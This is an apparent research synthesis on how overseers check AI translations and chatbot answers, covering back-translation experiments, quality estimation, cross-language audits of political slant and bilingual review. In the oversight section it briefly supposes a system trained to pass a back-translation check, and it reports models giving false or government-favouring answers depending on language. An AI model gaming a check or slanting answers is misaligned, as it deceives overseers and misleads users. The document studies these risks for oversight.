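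One instruction began "Hold the kidney medicine", which meant the patient should stop taking it until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. The Chinese version told the patient to keep taking it. The human back-translator exposed this mistake, but a program that confused the two senses of "hold" when translating in both directions might have hidden it.

The error rates depend on back-translation. A second translator rechecked the back-translations that looked inaccurate, but not those that looked accurate, so any error the first translator had corrected without noting it would have counted as a good translation. On the other hand, some of the translations counted as errors were correct translations of typing mistakes, such as "low back stain" for "low back strain".

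Later systems do better in some languages. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated at least 90 per cent of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese, but fewer into Russian. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors in Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese.

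### Physicians who could not read the Chinese

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. Each read 28 sentences from six real discharge instructions alongside Google Translate's Chinese versions. For each one, they decided whether to give the translation to a patient who could read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

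The physicians then judged the same sentences again with help. Thirty-five saw the Chinese translated back into English, also by Google Translate. The other 30 saw a rating from COMET-QE, a quality-estimation model, of whether the translation was consistent with the source, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it.

Three physicians who read both languages supplied the correct answers. They judged 15 of the 28 translations adequate and 13 inadequate. They also rated the clinical risk of each translation, discussing disagreements until they had a single rating, and considered nine a moderate, high or life-threatening risk.

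Mehandru and colleagues weighted the score for each decision by confidence. A correct decision scores *c*/5 and a wrong one −*c*/5, where *c* is the confidence rating. They averaged these scores over the 28 sentences and expressed the result as a percentage, which can range from −100 to 100.

| Help | Physicians | Mean score without help (SD) | Mean score with help (SD) | *p* value of the change |
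|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality estimate | 30 | 11.2 (15.3) | 19.6 (13.7) | 0.03 |
| Back-translation | 35 | 7.9 (11.4) | 8.6 (11.3) | 0.7 |

With help, the quality-estimate group scored 11 points higher than the back-translation group, a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations (*p* < 0.001). The quality-estimate group was already about three points ahead before either group received help.

Quality estimates helped overall because the translations they marked as consistent were usually adequate. COMET-QE marked 14 of the 28 translations as consistent, and ten of these were adequate. A physician who accepted those 14 and refused the rest would have judged 19 of the 28 correctly.

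But COMET-QE's estimates were often wrong for the risky translations. It rated two of the nine as consistent and five as keeping most of the meaning, and gave only two the lowest rating. Both translations rated consistent carried a moderate risk. The table gives the results that the paper reports for individual risky sentences, including all three with a high or life-threatening risk.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | Correct decisions with back-translation (%) | Correct decisions with quality estimate (%) |
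|---|---|---|---|
| Fainting caused by a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80 | 23 |
| Drinking fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
| A painkiller that causes drowsiness | Moderate | 71 | 43 |
| Surgeons draining the patient's knee | High | 91 | 37 |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94 | 53 |
| Epilepsy and three seizure medicines | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |

A physician who reads only English could easily spot some of these errors once they were translated back. According to a human translator, the Chinese version of the epilepsy sentence gave the diagnosis as "seizure of seizure" and recommended a week of "Clonazepam-am-bridge".

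Good translations can also come back in poor English. In the survey's sample item, "You were in the hospital" came back as "You are in the hospital". Chinese verbs have no tense, so the change may have arisen entirely in the back-translation. The quality-estimate group did better than the back-translation group on adequate translations and worse on inadequate ones. Since back-translation hardly changed the overall score, any gain on bad translations probably came with a loss on good ones. Some of its apparent success may therefore have come from making people more suspicious of translations in general.

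In a hospital, it may still be better to be too suspicious of a translation than too trusting, because rejecting a good one takes up an interpreter's time, while accepting a bad one can injure someone. The confidence-weighted score counts both mistakes equally, so a hospital mainly concerned with preventing harm could reasonably prefer back-translation, even though quality estimates scored higher overall.

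### Four kinds of help for people without Spanish

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They recruited 73 people and analysed the answers of 72, with 18 in each of four groups. Participants judged 20 translations, first without help and then with it. Bilingual annotators had classified ten as safe to share and ten as needing review.

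One group saw suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish. A second read a short assessment of the translation, written by the language model Llama 3. The third saw a back-translation by Google Translate, and the fourth saw a table of questions, each answered once from the original and once from the back-translation.

| Help | Correct without help (%) | Correct with help (%) | Confidence-weighted score with help | Changed from right to wrong (%) | Stayed wrong (%) |
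|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3 | 64.7 | 23.9 | 10.0 | 25.6 |
| Model's explanation | 63.4 | 69.3 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 18.1 |
| Back-translation | 60.3 | 71.6 | 38.8 | 7.2 | 21.1 |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9 | 76.5 | 48.8 | 7.8 | 15.3 |

Ki and colleagues use "over-reliance" for changing a right answer to a wrong one and "under-reliance" for failing to correct a wrong answer. "Appropriate reliance" covers the remaining decisions, which were all right in the end. Its rate was 72 per cent with back-translation and 77 per cent with the question-and-answer table.

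Every kind of help except error highlights improved accuracy significantly. The highlights marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read, and one participant called them "useless" for that reason. The model's explanations and back-translation received the same average helpfulness rating, 4.39 out of 5, but the explanations led more people to abandon correct answers.

The question-and-answer group finished with the highest accuracy, but it had also started highest. Back-translation produced a slightly larger gain (11.3 points against 10.6), and the final difference between the two was not statistically significant. With 18 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish which method is better.

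Back-translation helped people here accept good translations as well as reject bad ones, so it did not just make them more suspicious. The group that used it made 180 decisions about good translations and 180 about bad ones. Correct acceptances rose from 125 to 146, and correct rejections from 91 to 112. But people still approved a bad translation in 68 of those 180 decisions (38 per cent) after seeing it in English.

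The benefit was clearer partly because these errors were easier to expose than those in the medical study. GPT-4o had inserted them into human translations, and Google Translate produced the English back-translations, so the two systems were unlikely to share an error. In the medical study, Mehandru and colleagues used Google Translate for the back-translations even though it had made the original errors. Six of the ten bad translations here also contained a negation or a word changed to its opposite, and the selection favoured items on which the bilingual annotators agreed.

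### How the question-and-answer table works

The table comes from a method that Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, designed for people who can't read the target text. It has five steps:

1. A language model lists the separate facts in the source text, and a second program removes any that the text doesn't support.
2. Another language model writes questions about the source text, guided by those facts.
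3. A translation program puts the target text back into English.
4. The model that wrote the questions answers each one twice, using only the source text and then only the back-translation.
5. The user sees both answers, with a colour marking those that differ.

One of the method's sample Spanish sentences reports research on "a vaccine or a specific antiviral treatment" (in English translation). The planted error removes the vaccine. A suitable question would be "What are researchers working on?" The answer is "a vaccine or a specific antiviral treatment" from the source and "a specific antiviral treatment" from the back-translation. Someone skimming two long English sentences might miss the difference, but the table shows the two short answers side by side.

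The answers can also produce a score, which is the average similarity of the *N* pairs:

AskQE = (1/*N*) Σ *D*(answer from source, answer from back-translation).

*D* can be the F1 score for shared words. If articles are left out, all three words of the shorter answer occur in the five-word longer one, so *D* = 2 × 1 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75. If a second question received identical answers, the sentence would score 0.875. A reader can easily see from the table that the vaccine has gone, but can't tell this from the score.

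The score separated planted errors well, averaging 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for words negated or changed to their opposites. The gap was much smaller for errors that translation systems had made naturally in biomedical texts. Translations with no real error averaged 0.736, and those with a critical error averaged 0.688.

Ki and colleagues are too optimistic when they argue that a good return translator is unlikely to hide errors and will at worst add new ones, making the check too cautious. Questions about the English produced by Oksanen's trained return translator would often have received reassuring answers.

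The choice of questions also limits the method. It was poor at detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". For the COVID-19 texts, nearly half the questions were about quantities and definitions, and less than 1 per cent called for a judgement. If "crowd" became "mob", a question about where people gathered would still get the same answer.

### More confidence, but no better translations

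In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) studied people who could reword a text before sending it. Fifty-two English speakers wrote requests to enter in web forms, such as a message to a hotel, and a program translated them into Czech or Estonian. Depending on the trial, participants got a back-translation, highlights of possible errors, suggested paraphrases, a combination of these, or no help.

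Back-translation raised participants' confidence in the translations by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers who rated the translations found no significant improvement in overall quality. Across all the trials, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14, so confidence was a poor guide to quality.

Participants used the back-translation to fix mistakes. When the Czech translation of "I teach my son English" referred to teaching an Englishman, one participant changed "English" to "English language". But rewording could also move the text away from the message participants were supposed to convey. In trials with back-translation alone, the match between the translation and the participant's English improved by 0.33 points from an earlier draft to the final version, while the match between that English and the intended message fell by 0.24, largely offsetting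 the gain.

This doesn't contradict the findings of Ki and colleagues, because Zouhar and colleagues measured whether people could improve a translation, not whether they could tell good ones from bad. Most of the translations were good, with an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, so some of the extra confidence was justified. The physicians, who had seen many dangerous translations, rated their confidence in using Google Translate at work at only 1.6 out of 5.

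### A readable return text can hide lost content

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with 2026 models, whose back-translations are much less likely to be garbled. The closest recent work is *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which showed 306 people an English text, a Chinese text and a final English text presented as a back-translation of the Chinese. The final text was actually ChatGPT-4's paraphrase of the original, made to be easier to read. For some participants, a researcher had then restored much of the content lost in the paraphrase.

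For simple stories, people rated the fuller version 5.85 out of 7 on average and the looser one 5.27. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, they rated the two versions almost the same, at 5.23 and 5.21, although the looser version had lost far more and both texts were on the screen. Only 14 per cent of all the content words in the original and the looser version appeared in both, compared with 45 per cent for the fuller version.

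Mao and colleagues asked people to rate overall quality, and people might have done better if asked what was missing. They also collected ratings of the two versions in different periods, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study still gives a reason to doubt that more fluent models will make back-translation safer for untrained readers. The physicians caught dangerous errors partly because the English looked wrong, and a smooth summary of a difficult text lacks that warning sign.

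### From these experiments to oversight

The experiments contained far more bad translations than an overseer would normally see. Mehandru and colleagues chose error-prone sentences, and almost half their translations were inadequate. In Ki and colleagues' study, half were bad. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 translations are harmful, the rate Khoong and colleagues found for Chinese, and that the other 920 are good. If people decided as they did in Ki and colleagues' back-translation group, the results would be as follows.

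| | Without help | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Good translations accepted | 639 | 746 |
| Harmful translations accepted | 40 | 30 |
| Harmful share of those accepted | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Harmful share of those rejected | 12.6% | 22.3% |

Back-translation would improve both kinds of decision, but the overseer would still accept 30 harmful translations, and more than three-quarters of the translations they rejected would be good. An overseer used to good translations might also read less carefully than a participant who saw a bad one half the time.

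The errors were also accidental or planted without any attempt to deceive the reader, and many were visible in the English back-translation. A slant shared by both translators, or a system trained to pass the check, would leave fewer visible signs. It also helped that the physicians knew what a sensible discharge instruction looks like. Someone checking a translated political speech may have no similar idea of what the speaker should have said.

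An overseer who judges one sentence at a time might reasonably accept 40 softened criticisms, because each change is small. If the overseer also recorded which side each difference favours, even in accepted sentences, they could send the set to a bilingual reader when most of the differences favour the same side.

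## Comparing a model's answers across languages

A chatbot's answer to a question in Persian has no source text to check it against, but a tester can compare it with the answer to the same question in English. *Cross-lingual consistency* is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages.

### From a question to a measured difference

The kind of question a tester asks limits what the comparison can show. The tester can look up the answer to a factual question, such as whether a court annulled an election. When the question asks for an opinion, such as whether immigration is good for a country, the comparison may show that a model leans differently in two languages, but not which answer is right.

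If the translation of the question contains an error, the model answers a different question in each language, and the tester may blame the model for a difference that the translator caused. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *Clash of Languages* by translating only short phrases and assembling every prompt from that fixed stock. In "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies", for example, the topic, aspect, stance word and position can each be swapped for another.

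Someone then has to check the translations. Claude Opus 4.7 had translated the phrases into 15 languages, producing 1,770 in all, so the researchers used models from other families to check them. Two models translated each phrase back into English, and another rated how closely the result matched the original, giving 88.9 per cent of the phrases its top score. For a handful of questions, a bilingual reader is a better check and wouldn't take long.

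Because answers vary from run to run and with small changes in wording, the tester should ask several times, preferably in several wordings.

Researchers also need to score the answers on a common scale, for example from −1 (hostile to a government) to +1 (favourable). Coders who know which language an answer came from may find the slant they expect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) prevented this by translating English answers into Chinese and vice versa, so their coders always compared two texts in the same language without knowing which was the translation.

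The last step is to separate the effect of language from the ordinary variation between repeated answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) did this for ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Just before the US midterm elections, 160 users asked the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two answers with memory off differed somewhat in partisan slant. An answer with memory on and one with it off differed by 0.12 standard deviations more, on average, and only this excess counts as an effect of memory. A tester comparing languages can ask each question twice in each language, then subtract the difference between same-language answers from the difference between answers in different languages.

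### How often the answers agree

The simplest measure of consistency is the *agreement rate*, the share of questions to which a model gives the same coded answer in two languages. With more than two languages, a tester can average the rate over all pairs of languages.

Noise lowers this rate even when language makes no difference. Suppose that a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability *p* in English and *q* in Swahili. The chance that an English answer and a Swahili answer disagree is

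*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

Two English answers disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two Swahili answers with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of these two figures from the first leaves

(*p* − *q*)².

If a model answers "yes" to a question 80 per cent of the time in English and 60 per cent in Swahili, its English and Swahili answers will differ in 44 per cent of comparisons. But two answers in the same language will differ 40 per cent of the time on average, so the change of language adds only 4 percentage points. A tester who asked once in each language could easily attribute every contradiction to the language.

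### Consistent answers and correct answers

Suppose that a tester asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions of fact in English and Swahili and then looks up the correct answers.

| | Swahili answer correct | Swahili answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English answer correct | 70 | 12 |
| English answer wrong | 8 | 10 |

The model gives matching answers to 80 of the 100 questions, 70 that it gets right in both languages and 10 that it gets wrong in both, so the agreement rate is 80 per cent. A tester who hasn't looked up the correct answers can't tell how many of the 80 are right. A model with 45 questions right in both languages and 35 wrong in both would have the same agreement rate and far more errors. The 20 disagreements are more informative, because at least one answer in each pair must be wrong.

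A developer could raise the agreement rate to 100 per cent by making the model translate its English answers into Swahili. The Swahili answers would then be right 82 times instead of 78, but eight that had been correct would become wrong. Comparing the two languages could not reveal those errors, because the answers would always agree.

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) propose a subtler way to make models consistent. They tested political statements in 33 languages, using human translations, and found that the same statement drew different responses in different languages. To reduce these differences, they adjusted the internal activity of two small open models so that their representations of political ideas in every language lined up with the English ones. They also steered the models towards neutral answers, so the method does more than spread English opinions.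 But because English is the reference, a slant in how a model represents an idea in English could carry over to the other languages.

### Where a model puts the middle

Many political questions have no agreed answer, so Amayuelas and colleagues compared each model's neutral writing with its own partisan writing. They tested 11 models from nine developers in five countries, in 16 languages and on 14 topics. For each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request, about 74,000 passages in all.

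The *neutral point* of a cell is where the neutral passages fall between the model's own two sides. To find it, the researchers turned each passage into an embedding, *x*. A simple classifier learned the weights *β* that best separated the ten passages in favour from the ten against. Each neutral passage then received the score

*s* = 2 / (1 + e^(−*β* · *x*)) − 1,

which is close to +1 if the passage resembles the case in favour and close to −1 if it resembles the case against. The researchers did this with three embedding models, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them.

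On immigration, for example, the neutral point averaged over all 11 models was 0.47 units above the topic's average in French and 0.45 below it in English. Articles that the models wrote as neutral were thus closer to their own case for immigration in French than in English. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in all the scores came from each source:

| Source of variation | Share of all variation (%) | Share of systematic variation (%) |
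|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.43 | 62 |
| Topic alone | 3.13 | 26 |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.43 | 12 |
| Differences between passages in the same cell | 88.02 | – |

Language explains about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. Hardly any of the variation due to language comes from one language leaning the same way across topics. The neutral points for Chinese and Portuguese were 1.2 units apart on public transport, in the same direction for all 11 models, but on most other topics the gap narrowed or reversed. The widest gap was on democracy, where Arabic passages were 1.67 units closer to the case in favour than Japanese ones.

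The comparison between language and model leaves out the 88 per cent of variation within cells. Each of the ten neutral passages in a cell came from a different prompt, and the share hardly changed when the researchers reran five models at the setting that minimises randomness, so they attribute it mainly to wording. Averaging ten passages divides this variance by ten, to 8.80 per cent of the total, which is about the same as the 8.76 per cent that comes from language differences within a single model. Ten answers are too few to establish that one model leans a certain way on one topic in one language. The averages over 11 models are much more reliable.

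Another limitation is that the neutral point is relative. If a model's criticism of a government is mild in Thai, a balanced Thai article will look critical by comparison. If its favourable, hostile and neutral passages all shift towards the government by the same amount, the neutral point stays where it was. The scores also match human judgement only roughly. For single passages, they correlated with bilingual or native readers' ratings at between 0.31 and 0.37, while two human raters correlated at 0.64. For topic averages, the scores' correlation with readers' ratings was between 0.51 and 0.77.

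### Questions about China in Chinese and English

In a study published in *Nature*, Waight and colleagues tested for a slant in a known direction. They examined whether state control of the media affects language models through their training data. In one preregistered experiment, they asked GPT-3.5 questions about political leaders, institutions and systems in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that reflected more positively on its subject.

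Raters chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time for 70 questions about China, but only 52.8 per cent of the time for 191 questions about other subjects, which is about what guessing would produce. The model was therefore not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

Translating answers to hide their original language could have introduced a slant. Showing some pairs in English and others in Chinese partly protects against this. If the translator always made texts kinder to China, it would do so to the Chinese answer in pairs shown in English and to the English answer in pairs shown in Chinese, so the two effects would roughly cancel.

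A language model acting as judge rated the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 72.6 per cent of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, but not by how much.

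The evidence on the cause is unusually good for this subject. Waight and colleagues searched an open collection of training data and found that 1.64 per cent of its Chinese documents overlapped heavily with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share was almost 24 per cent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. They then further trained Llama 2, a model with little Chinese in its original training data, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

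Finally, they examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. The less free a country's press, the more models tended to favour that country when answering in its language rather than in English. This result is a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data the commercial models were trained on. But the training experiment shows that the proposed cause can produce the effect.

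Most of those models are now old. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of questions to more recent ones in English, Russian, Spanish, and Simplified and Traditional Chinese. It scored answers from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable), with mixed answers at 0. Most of the models, including American ones, gave more favourable answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models.

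Answers were also slightly more favourable in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Mistranslation is a less likely explanation here because the same question can be almost identical in the two scripts. The difference fits the idea that a model draws on text from the places that use the script.

The score depends on some choices by the tester. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if, for example, it agrees with an official position, even if that position is true. Refusals are also hard to score, and readers of the published charts can count them as 0 or +1, or leave them out. Requiring a yes or no instead of a free answer sometimes changed the results substantially, and it made models more likely to reason about which response was expected.

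### The Romanian election and other audits

Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* audits answers about elections, wars and foreign influence. It checks separately whether each answer matches the facts and whether the answer changes with the language. Its September collection contains 23 audits from 22 to 26 September 2026.

One of Policy Genome's questions to Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus was why the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election had been annulled. A court had annulled the electoral process on 6 December 2024. In two of three rounds of testing, all without web search, the English and Romanian answers denied that the annulment had happened, while the Russian answers confirmed it. One English answer said that "the election itself remains fully intact".

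The court's decision shows that the English answer was the false one. The comparison alone could not have shown this, and an overseer worried about Russian propaganda might have guessed that the Russian answer was false. Policy Genome warns against concluding that Qwen is more accurate in Russian. When Policy Genome reworded its question about the election, all three English answers confirmed the annulment. The denial depended on the question's wording as well as its language, as the large variation within cells in *Clash of Languages* would suggest.

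Three rounds are also very few. If a model gives three answers of one kind and three of another for reasons unrelated to language, all the answers of one kind will still fall in one language, and all the others in the second, one time in ten. An auditor who examines many questions and models will find some of these splits by chance. Qwen's denial was an error however the answers divided, but showing that language caused it would require more repetitions.

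Policy Genome also publishes cases where it found no difference between languages. It asked the seven models whether the US president can cancel or postpone the 2026 congressional elections, and whether enough non-citizens vote to change the outcome of federal elections. It confirmed no difference in meaning between languages for any model on either question. These results make its other findings more credible, because a method that found differences everywhere would be hard to trust.

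Larger samples can give considerably different results. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that earlier audits overstated how often chatbots repeat Kremlin narratives, mainly because they tested a few models on a small number of questions. In their larger study, leading chatbots repeated these narratives much less often than those audits had found, and when they gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

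### When a difference is not a distortion

If a model confirms an event in one language and denies it in another, one of the answers is false. Most differences are less clear-cut, and several have innocent explanations.

Prompts in different languages may not mean the same thing. In *Clash of Languages*, the rating model flagged 29 of the 225 translated stance words as possibly having the wrong polarity, as if "questioning" had become "supporting". Human reviewers have not finished checking these. To estimate how much wording matters, Amayuelas and colleagues compared neutral passages whose prompts used different near-synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, while changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085.

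The researchers conclude that another translation would have to change the answers substantially more than a synonym does to account for the whole language effect. That is quite possible, since a new translation could change the topic, the aspect and the rest of the sentence as well as the stance word. It is also odd that the answers in Chinese and Portuguese differ so much on public transport, which is not a common subject of propaganda. A second, independent set of translations, which the researchers acknowledge they don't have, would show how much of the effect comes from the language and how much from these particular phrases.

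Even a good translation can use a word that covers a different set of cases. Policy Genome asked Grok 4.6 five times in each language whether Marine Le Pen's party, National Rally, is pro-Russian. Every Ukrainian answer opened with "yes" and every French one with "no". If five answers of each kind were divided between the languages at random, they would split this cleanly only once in 126 times, so the difference is probably real. But both sets of answers acknowledged the party's ties to Russia. The French answers used "pro-Russian" to mean something like acting for the Kremlin, while the Ukrainian ones applied it to a history of ties and sympathetic positions. The model may have described the same party accurately in both languages but used different definitions of the label. Asking about particular loans, votes or meetings would avoid the problem.

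A difference between answers may also be appropriate to the reader. Someone who asks in French which number to call in an emergency probably needs a different answer from someone who asks in Japanese. Ozerov suspected that models use language as a clue to where the user is, and tested this by telling models that they worked for a company in a particular country. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Adapting an emergency number to the user's location is helpful, but few people would defend adapting a description of a government's human rights record that way.

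Local context can also make omissions hard to judge. Policy Genome asked GPT-5.6 Sol about Russian interference in France's presidential elections. The English, Russian and German answers described attacks on likely candidates for 2027, but none of the three French answers did. The question didn't name an election, so the French answers may have been about earlier ones. Policy Genome recommends a follow-up question that names the 2027 campaign.

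In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas and colleagues found no significant correlation between the neutral points and World Values Survey results on any of 11 topics. This weakens the explanation that the differences between languages reflect what their speakers believe, but doesn't rule it out, because a test with only 16 languages could have missed a moderate relationship.

When a chatbot can search the web, it may find different pages in each language. In Policy Genome's September audits, the saved search results included Russian state or state-linked media for 14 of 98 Russian answers and for none of the 98 matching English ones. Some of the saved lists are incomplete, and the model may not have used every page in them.

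Policy Genome's *Case* (2026) follows one such page. Mistral Medium 3.5 was asked in Russian whether Armenia's 2026 election had denied voters a real choice. Its search returned the same article from a site under EU sanctions in two rounds, but the model used it differently. In one round, the answer repeated the article's arguments in the same order and largely agreed with them. In the next, it concluded that voters did have a real choice and attributed the article's arguments to "some analysts".

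Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of answers about Iran in Persian, found that search can matter more than the choice of model. When seven models used the same search index, their average scores differed by at most about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 3. To tell whether a difference comes from the search or from the model, a tester can repeat the questions with search off, or give the model the same documents in both languages.

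If the answers still differ after a tester has used two independent translations, named the country and date, repeated the questions and controlled the search results, the tester has good evidence that the model itself responds to the language. The tester still needs a fact or an outside standard to show which answer is distorted, and both answers may be.

### When the distortion is in every language

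Suppose that the slant of an answer has two parts, *c*, which is the same in every language, and *d*, which depends on the language. The difference between a Chinese and an English answer is

(*c* + *d*_Chinese) − (*c* + *d*_English) = *d*_Chinese − *d*_English.

Comparing a model's answers across languages does not reveal a bias that is equally strong in all of them, however large it is. A model that praised a government equally in every language would pass with a perfect agreement rate.

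Comparing a model's answers across languages misses any slant the answers share. Waight and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99 per cent of their prompts, in both English and Chinese. The additional training on Chinese state news also affected Llama 2's English answers, though less than its Chinese ones, so the gap between the languages understates the training's total influence. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could close the gap, for example by translating every question behind the scenes, without removing its underlying cause.

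*Clash of Languages* found a pattern that comparing languages would not reveal, because the languages share it. Amayuelas and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether models gave equal help with requests to argue for and against the same position. It judged 14.5 per cent of 12,318 pairs unequal, and these favoured the case for the position 11.5 times as often as the case against. All 11 models favoured the case for, and in every language they hedged more when arguing against. Some of this may be defensible, since one might want a model to be more careful when it argues against gender equality.

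Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem either. Amayuelas and colleagues predicted each model's pattern of neutral points from the average of the other ten, and the predictions correlated with the actual pattern at 0.61 on average. They estimate that the correlation would be about 0.9 without the noise from small samples. If one model's neutral article in Thai is unusually close to the case against AI regulation, a second model's article probably will be too, just as models tend to share errors of fact. However, all the models received the same translated prompts, so a flawed phrase could have skewed all their answers in the same way.

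Changing models can still reduce a slant. The judge found unequal help in 30.8 per cent of pairs from Cohere's Aya Expanse but only 0.4 per cent of those from Gemini 3 Flash, and the other two judges' ratings gave no sign that Gemini was favouring its own answers. On questions about China, the choice between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o clearly matters. A second model is least useful when both were trained on the same one-sided text, so the best choice is one whose training makes it unlikely to share the suspected slant. For a question like the one about Romania's election, checking the court's annulment decision is better than comparing languages or models, because it would reveal the error even if every model gave the wrong answer in every language.

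## Review by people who read both languages

Back-translation and cross-language comparison both produce cases that only a bilingual reader can settle. But bilingual reviewers miss some changes of meaning and disagree about others, and some reviewers have a stake in the answer. A well-designed review lets an overseer measure these weaknesses.

### Setting up a review

The overseer draws a sample of translations and gives each one to at least two reviewers, who work separately. They see the source and target texts side by side and mark the exact words where the meaning differs. They need to be able to mark either text, because an omission leaves nothing to mark in the target. For each mark they record the kind of shift and its severity, as in MQM, and also its direction, which MQM does not ask for. Some invented entries, with English again standing in for both languages:

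| Source text | What the target text conveys | Kind of shift | Severity | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police fired on the crowd. | Shots were fired at the crowd. | Deleted agent | Major | Favours the police |
| Witnesses said that ballots were missing. | Witnesses alleged that ballots were missing. | Changed certainty | Minor | Favours the election officials |
| The march began at ten. | The march began at eleven. | Changed fact | Minor | None |

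A reviewer's own opinions can most easily affect the entry for the direction of a change in meaning. As one precaution, the reviewer can translate the marked words literally into English. Someone else then sees the translation and the source wording in random order, without labels, and says which is kinder to the police.

Finally, an adjudicator who also reads both languages settles the disagreements. The overseer should keep the reviewers' original marks, because the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many shifts both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 real shifts, the other finds 28, and 20 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 20 of the second's 28, or 71 per cent. If the first reviewer caught the same share of all shifts, the sample contains about 30 / 0.71 = 42. Together they found 38, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if some shifts are hard for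 everyone to see, and it is invalid if the reviewers conferred.

### The committee method

Survey researchers have a similar procedure called TRAPD, for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. As Behr and Hanke (2019) describe it in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, two people translate the questionnaire, a team compares and reconciles their versions, and someone makes the final decisions. The researchers then test the questionnaire on respondents and record the problems and choices. The method comes from the European Social Survey, and Behr and Hanke think its main advantage is that people assess the translation in its own language.

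A translation committee discusses wording from the start because its purpose is to produce a good text. When an overseer wants evidence about an existing text, early discussion can spoil that evidence, since one confident reviewer may talk the others out of an objection. The group that reviewed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi included both of its translators, who could have swayed the others. If reviewers submit their marks before they meet, the overseer gets their independent judgments and still benefits from the discussion.

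Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, compared expert committees with back-translation. They produced four French versions of an English health questionnaire, using both methods, either one alone, or neither. Fifteen bilingual people compared the versions with the original and ranked those that had been through a committee best (*p* = 0.0026). The errors they found concerned style, intensity, frequency or time frame, breadth, and meaning.

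Epstein and colleagues also assigned the four versions at random to 4,074 patients with arthritis, kidney failure or diabetes. The patients' answers did not differ significantly between versions. Either the differences the bilingual readers noticed were too small to affect how patients answered, or the statistical tests could not detect their effect.

According to the paper's title, the committee added value and back-translation did not. The paper's conclusion is milder and gives back-translation a "moderate impact". The experiment used one questionnaire and one pair of languages, and Behr and Hanke warn that such results may depend as much on the people involved as on the method. The ranking also favours committees to some extent, because the 15 judges did much the same job as a committee. The experiment is still the most direct evidence that reading the target text improves a translation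 in ways that back-translation does not.

Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, examined what back-translation had missed in the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. She had other people repeat the official comparison between the English original and the back-translations, and they did not consistently flag the same problems. She then had native speakers check the translations themselves. Back-translation had uncovered some real problems, but it had also raised false alarms and missed many problems.

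Behr and Hanke give an example of each outcome. The German translator rendered "campaigning", in a question about charities, as *Wahlkampf*. The back-translation read "election campaigning" and exposed the mistake. In another question, "downhearted and depressed" came back as "low and depressed", which looks fine. But the German word was *depressiv*, which sounds more like a diagnosis than a mood, and English uses "depressed" for both. The false alarm came from "a club, society or an association", which came back as "an association, a collective or a federation".

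Many practitioners still use back-translation. In *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires*, Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues (2017) describe a general consensus among the main organisations in their field that reviewing the back-translation is an important step.

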